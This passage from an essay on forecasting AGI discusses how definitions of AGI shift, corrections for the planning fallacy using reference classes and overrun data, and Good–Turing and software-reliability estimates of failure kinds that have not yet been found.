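OpenAI's own definition of AGI would be a more natural test. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had not reported an Astra result for GDPval, its benchmark of real workplace tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Astra ranked below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that version, according to Live Science.

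| Standard | Set before Astra? | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Yes, in 2018 | No GDPval result from OpenAI |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | Yes, in 2024 | Perhaps one or two, by Marcus's estimate |
| Patel: automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Yes, in 2025 | Nobody has shown that it can |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, but ARC Prize said it wouldn't prove AGI | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
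| Huang: "AGI has arrived" | No standard given | None given |

Nobody has shown that Astra meets any of the earlier standards for AGI, so refusing to call it AGI doesn't require changing the standard. Some people have instead lowered it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued early in 2026, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that those who say AGI is here have weakened the term. It originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, they write, and some people now use it for high scores on benchmarks. They are right that Huang's billion-dollar app is a lower standard. But the older meaning is less settled than they suggest, because researchers have never agreed on one definition.

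### Discovery or evasion

Redefining AGI after a task is solved is more likely to reflect a discovery if someone had claimed beforehand that solving it would be sufficient for AGI. Hofstadter made such a claim in a book eighteen years before Deep Blue's victory, so anyone could see that he had been wrong and learn from it. Patel's claim about Gemini 3 is weaker evidence, because in 2025 he was reporting what he would have believed in 2020, and people's memories of their old opinions are unreliable. ARC Prize had denied in advance that solving its benchmark would be sufficient and was planning harder versions, so it had no failed claim to revise when Astra did well.

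It also helps to name the specific ability that is missing. "It can't learn a client's preferences over six months" is a more useful objection than "It doesn't really understand" because it gives developers something to build and forecasters something to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have likewise named reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they helped write a paper proposing that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. Two agents can both be right 90% of the time, but a business can plan much more easily around one that fails on the same tasks every day than one that fails on different tasks each day.

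Finally, the new test has to be set before the results come in. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If AI passes the second test and most knowledge work still isn't automated, he will have been wrong about learning on the job, just as he was about reasoning. The testing conditions also need to be fixed in advance, since the choice of harness changed Astra's score by 37 points.

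Helen Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, would largely stop using the word "AGI". She advises people to name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a human, and to say why it matters. A forecast about a named milestone is much harder to reinterpret later.

People who do change their definition should keep the old forecast on record. Suppose that in 2020 someone defined AGI as a system that understands language, learns from a few examples and reasons, and expected it in 2035. In 2026 she decides that such systems already exist, adds learning on the job to her definition, and expects AGI in 2036. She was at least nine years too pessimistic about the abilities she named and too optimistic about what they would achieve. Her 2036 date is a first forecast under the new definition, so comparing it with 2035 would wrongly suggest that her forecast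 had slipped by a year.

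## How can a forecast allow for parts that nobody has found yet?

Even when a target's definition is fixed, nobody knows all its parts in advance. In his forecast of a superhuman coder, Lifland estimated 37 months for the gaps he could name and added a guess of 5.5 months for any others. Forecasters can look for better evidence than a guess by checking how far similar projects overran, how often new kinds of failure still turn up, and how much different forecasting methods disagree.

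### Why plans run late

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe the "planning fallacy", which is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when their earlier projects ran late. They thought the cause was that people study the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If twenty such disturbances each have a 5% chance of happening, independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

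1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. People often add some time for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky found that they rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate. Lifland's 5.5 months, about 15% of his named gaps, could be an example.

Knowing about the fallacy doesn't prevent it. Buehler (1994) describes people who know that their predictions are usually unrealistic and still expect the next task to go to plan. Kahneman had seen this while writing a textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked a member who knew of similar teams how they had done. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the man replied that about 40% had never finished and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven or eight years. He had known this but hadn't used it in his own forecast.

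### Correcting a plan with past overruns

Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar projects. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. If his predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with actual sales, he should move his estimate towards the average:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

New technologies are hard to compare in years or dollars, so Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns, because the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. Suppose that similar projects took 1.5 times as long as planned, and a forecaster expects hers to finish on schedule. With the same correlation of 0.6, she should expect it to take 1.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 1.5) = 1.2 times as long as planned, so a 24-month plan becomes about 29 months. Kahneman and Tversky warned that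 nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

The answer depends heavily on which projects count as similar. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared planned and actual costs for 11,011 projects in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. On average, solar farms went 1% over budget, information technology projects 73%, and nuclear waste stores 233%. They attribute much of the difference to whether a project repeats a standard unit or needs its own design. AI development involves both kinds of work. Adding chips to a data centre is a little like adding panels to a solar farm, while inventing a way for models to learn on the job needs a new design.

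The average overrun for IT projects, which seem the natural comparison, is misleading because a few enormous overruns raise it. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of 4,677 projects, found that the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate, while the median project came in on budget. Multiplying a median forecast by 1.8 would therefore be the wrong correction. The median may need little change, but the forecast should give a much higher chance of a very long delay.

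Delays had a heavy tail too. For the 962 projects with schedule data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution with an index of 2.3, starting at an overrun of 8%. It implies that 24% of the projects above that threshold took more than twice the planned time and about 10% took more than three times.

They suspect that the worst overruns come from parts that depend on one another. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one component overran and passed the same overrun on to every component that depended on it. The total costs had a heavy tail even though the first overrun was equally likely to be any size within its range. Dependence can therefore produce such a tail, but the simulation doesn't show that it did so in the real projects, because the researchers chose how the components were connected and how far a problem spread.

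Their data leave out cancelled projects, so the true record is probably worse. The builders of a payroll system also know that such a system is possible, whereas nobody knows whether a particular approach to AGI can work. Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts, such as when leukaemia would be cured, had almost no useful reference class. AGI may be another such case.

But people are too quick to call their projects unique. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who consider their project unique perform significantly worse than other managers. Engineers planning fusion power stations have no earlier ones to learn from, but leading institutions have begun to adjust their cost estimates using overruns on other kinds of project, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). They can choose how cautious to be, for example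 by budgeting enough to leave only a 20% chance of an overrun. An AI forecaster can likewise add an allowance based on several reference classes and give a wide range, even if no class matches perfectly.

She could also use her own past revisions. In the discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, one commenter recalls expecting AGI in 2025 and then moving the date to 2030. If each later delay is half as long as the one before, the next dates would be 2032.5 and 2033.75, and later ones would approach 2035. Someone who trusted this pattern should therefore forecast 2035 immediately. But one past revision is hardly enough to establish a pattern.

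### How AI 2027 has done so far

Earlier AI forecasts are a closer comparison than payroll systems. At the end of 2025, the

 overall pace of AI progress had been about 65% of what the scenario *AI 2027* predicted, by its forecasters' own estimate. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) bases this estimate on a check of the scenario's numerical predictions. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, the forecasters put the overall pace at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

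If progress stays at 70% of the predicted pace, a forecast of 24 months becomes

24 / 0.7 ≈ 34 months

At 65% it becomes 37 months, and at 90% about 27.

The 65% figure is uncertain. The forecasters averaged their results by category, such as revenue or compute, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute and they didn't want it to dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizons had grown at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a corrected trajectory, but at 66% when measured against the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error. The forecasters gave coding uplift a low grade partly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping in early 2025. In reply to readers, AI Futures Project agreed that this grade was arguably too harsh.

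The correction is also specific to one scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding in 2027, but Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030, so dividing his forecast by 0.7 would correct an error he hadn't made. Other people made different errors, including some in the opposite direction in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed. And if METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, a correction based on 2025 may already be out of date.

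This kind of grade measures only the speed of progress on things that somebody had thought to predict. Forecasters can use it to correct their estimates of speed, but it can't show whether their list of remaining work is complete.

### Counting what has turned up only once

Records of failures give more direct evidence about the list. Suppose that testers log 50 failures by an AI agent and sort them by kind, and that 12 are of kinds that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

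12 / 50 = 0.24

or 24%. To see why, take each failure out of the log in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 49. For 12 of the 50 it doesn't, so each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed Good–Turing estimation while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War (The Fuzzing Book, *When To Stop Fuzzing*). Sampson's *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation* gives the example of someone who logs a thousand birds in a garden, 58 of them blackbirds. If she estimates the chance that the next bird is a blackbird as 58 in 1,000, and does the same for every other species she has logged, the chances add up to 100% and leave no chance of seeing a new species, such as a nightingale. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to software testing, where someone who has found no security holes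 after a week of searching wants to know how likely it is that one remains.

With only 50 failures, the estimate's typical error can be as large as about 11 percentage points, based on the error bounds in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017). The testers would need about 200 failures to halve that.

Nor does 24% say how many kinds are missing, since the new failures could all be of one common kind or of a thousand rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a rough minimum, for which the testers also need the number of kinds they have seen exactly twice. If that is 6, at least

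12² / (2 × 6) = 12

kinds are probably still unseen.

To turn the estimate into time, a forecaster must also assume how much work it takes to fix each kind of failure. The simplest assumption is that the work is proportional to how often the failure occurs. The known kinds would then account for 76% of the work. If Lifland's 37 months covered exactly those kinds, the total would be 37 / 0.76, or about 49 months, and his allowance for unknown kinds would be 12 months instead of 5.5. Even 12 months could easily be too low, because rare failures can be the hardest to fix, as the developers of self-driving cars found.

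The result also depends on how testers define a kind. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 agent mistakes into 78 types, so an estimate based on those types could never exceed 1.1%. With types that broad, a mistake unlike any before it would probably still fit one of them.

Software engineers have another approach, which uses the time between failures. In 1972, Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda proposed a model in which a program starts with a fixed number of faults, each equally likely to cause a failure. If it starts with N faults and engineers have fixed k, failures occur at a rate of

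φ × (N − k)

where φ is the rate for a single fault. Suppose that failures occur once a day at first and once every two days after engineers have fixed ten faults. The rate has halved, so half of the faults must be gone, and ten are left. If the wait has grown only from 1 day to 1.25, the rate is still 80% of what it was. The ten were then a fifth of the total, and forty are left. If the wait hasn't grown at all, the model puts no limit on the number remaining.

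Real faults differ in how often they cause failures. Engineers tend to find the frequent ones first, so the failure rate falls faster than the number of faults, and the model underestimates how many are left. It also assumes that every repair works and creates no new faults.

Both methods can miss failures that appear only after developers have fixed others. Suppose 47 of an agent's 50 runs end at the same login page, and the other three fail later in three different ways. The Good–Turing estimate is 3 / 50, or 6%, even though every run that got past the login page failed in a way that no other run had. Once developers fix the login problem, most runs will reach later steps, and the log contains almost no information about those. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, repairs can only reduce the number of faults that can cause failures, but here a repair exposes more of them.

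Testers can reduce this problem by correcting an agent's first mistake by hand, letting it continue, and logging what goes wrong next. They also need to sample the kind of real work the target requires, because a benchmark log can't contain failures on work the benchmark leaves out.

### When two methods disagree

A forecast based on a list and one based on a scale can go wrong in different ways, so a forecaster can combine them. Suppose a list gives an automated coder a 20% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of taking more than five, while a trend on a scale gives 60% and 10%. A forecaster who trusts both equally can average the probabilities to get a 40% chance within three years and a 30% chance of more than five.

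If she had used only the scale, she would have put the chance of a wait longer than five years at just 10%. The extra 20 percentage points allow for the possibility that the scale misses something. She should average the probabilities rather than the two median dates, because a single date in between would hide how far apart the two methods' estimates are.

She can revise the weights as results come in. If the scale gave a milestone a 60% chance of being reached by the end of the year, the list gave it 30%, and it is reached in time, the scale should now get twice the weight of the list.

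Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they use the same data. Costa audited 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Lifland and Jurkovic used time horizons both in their trend forecast and for the largest gap on Lifland's list. An error in METR's doubling time would shift both forecasts in the same direction, so they could still agree. A forecaster could learn more by comparing a time-horizon trend with a list whose estimates come from failures on real jobs.

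### One complete update

Suppose at the start of 2027, a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do all the work of a small software team. The next subtask is to write fixes that maintainers accept as often as human ones. She writes down a 20% chance that once AI can do this, it will be able to do all the team's work.

If it isn't, she can name seven more parts. In a log of 50 failures by current agents, 15 are of kinds seen only once, so she assumes that the named parts are 70% of what would remain, and expects 7 / 0.7 = 10 parts. Counting the subtask itself, the expected number of parts left is

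1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9

At six months each, the target is due in 54 months, in July 2031.

Developers solve the subtask in four months, but AI still can't do the team's work. The sufficiency claim has failed, so she raises the expected number of remaining parts from nine to ten before looking at any other evidence. She then takes a new log of failures, because the old one couldn't include any that the unsolved subtask was hiding. The subtask was solved two months faster than she had estimated, and she thinks half of that gain will carry over to other parts, so she lowers her estimate from six months per part to five.

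The method that solved the subtask might also solve three of the seven named parts, with only 10 of the 50 failures in the new log being of kinds that appear once. Four named parts would then be left, and she would expect 4 / 0.8 = 5 in all. She could instead find two unlisted parts in the new log, with 20 of the 50 failures being of kinds that appear once. Nine named parts would then be left, and she would expect 9 / 0.6 = 15 in all.

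| | Before the success | The method solves other parts | New problems appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected parts left | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Months per part | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Months already passed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total months from January 2027 | 54 | 29 | 79 |
| Expected date | July 2031 | June 2029 | August 2033 |

Developers were equally quick in both outcomes, but the date moves about two years earlier in one and two years later in the other. At five months per part, the success makes the date earlier only if she now expects fewer than ten remaining parts. If she expected exactly ten, the date would stay the same, since 4 + 10 × 5 = 54.

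### Does the allowance count the same delay twice?

An estimate of speed may already include the time that developers spent on surprises. Suppose that over the last five years, they solved ten parts from a forecaster's list and five that weren't on it. They took six months per listed part, or four months per part of any kind. If her new list has ten parts and she expects five more surprises, she can calculate the time left in either of two ways:

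10 × 6 = 60 months

15 × 4 = 60 months

If she multiplies fifteen parts by six months, she gets 90 months, which counts the unlisted parts twice. A forecast that allows for unlisted parts therefore has to use a speed calculated from all parts, listed or not, as in the worked update.

Adjusting a forecast for past overruns can count the same problems twice. The IT estimates that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied typically included up to 15% for contingencies, so the overruns came on top of a small allowance. A forecaster who has already added a large allowance based on her own failure logs shouldn't also multiply the new total by the full overrun. Likewise, if progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted because researchers ran into unexpected problems, dividing by 0.7 already allows for more problems of that sort.

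But the past rate of progress covers only the work that somebody measured. If METR's tasks never required an agent to settle a misunderstanding between two colleagues, the trend in time horizons doesn't include any delay while AI systems learn to do that, and the forecaster still has to allow for it. She can check the size of her combined corrections by applying them to old forecasts whose outcomes she knows. If the corrections would have turned two-year forecasts into four-year ones for milestones that took three years, she is adding too much.
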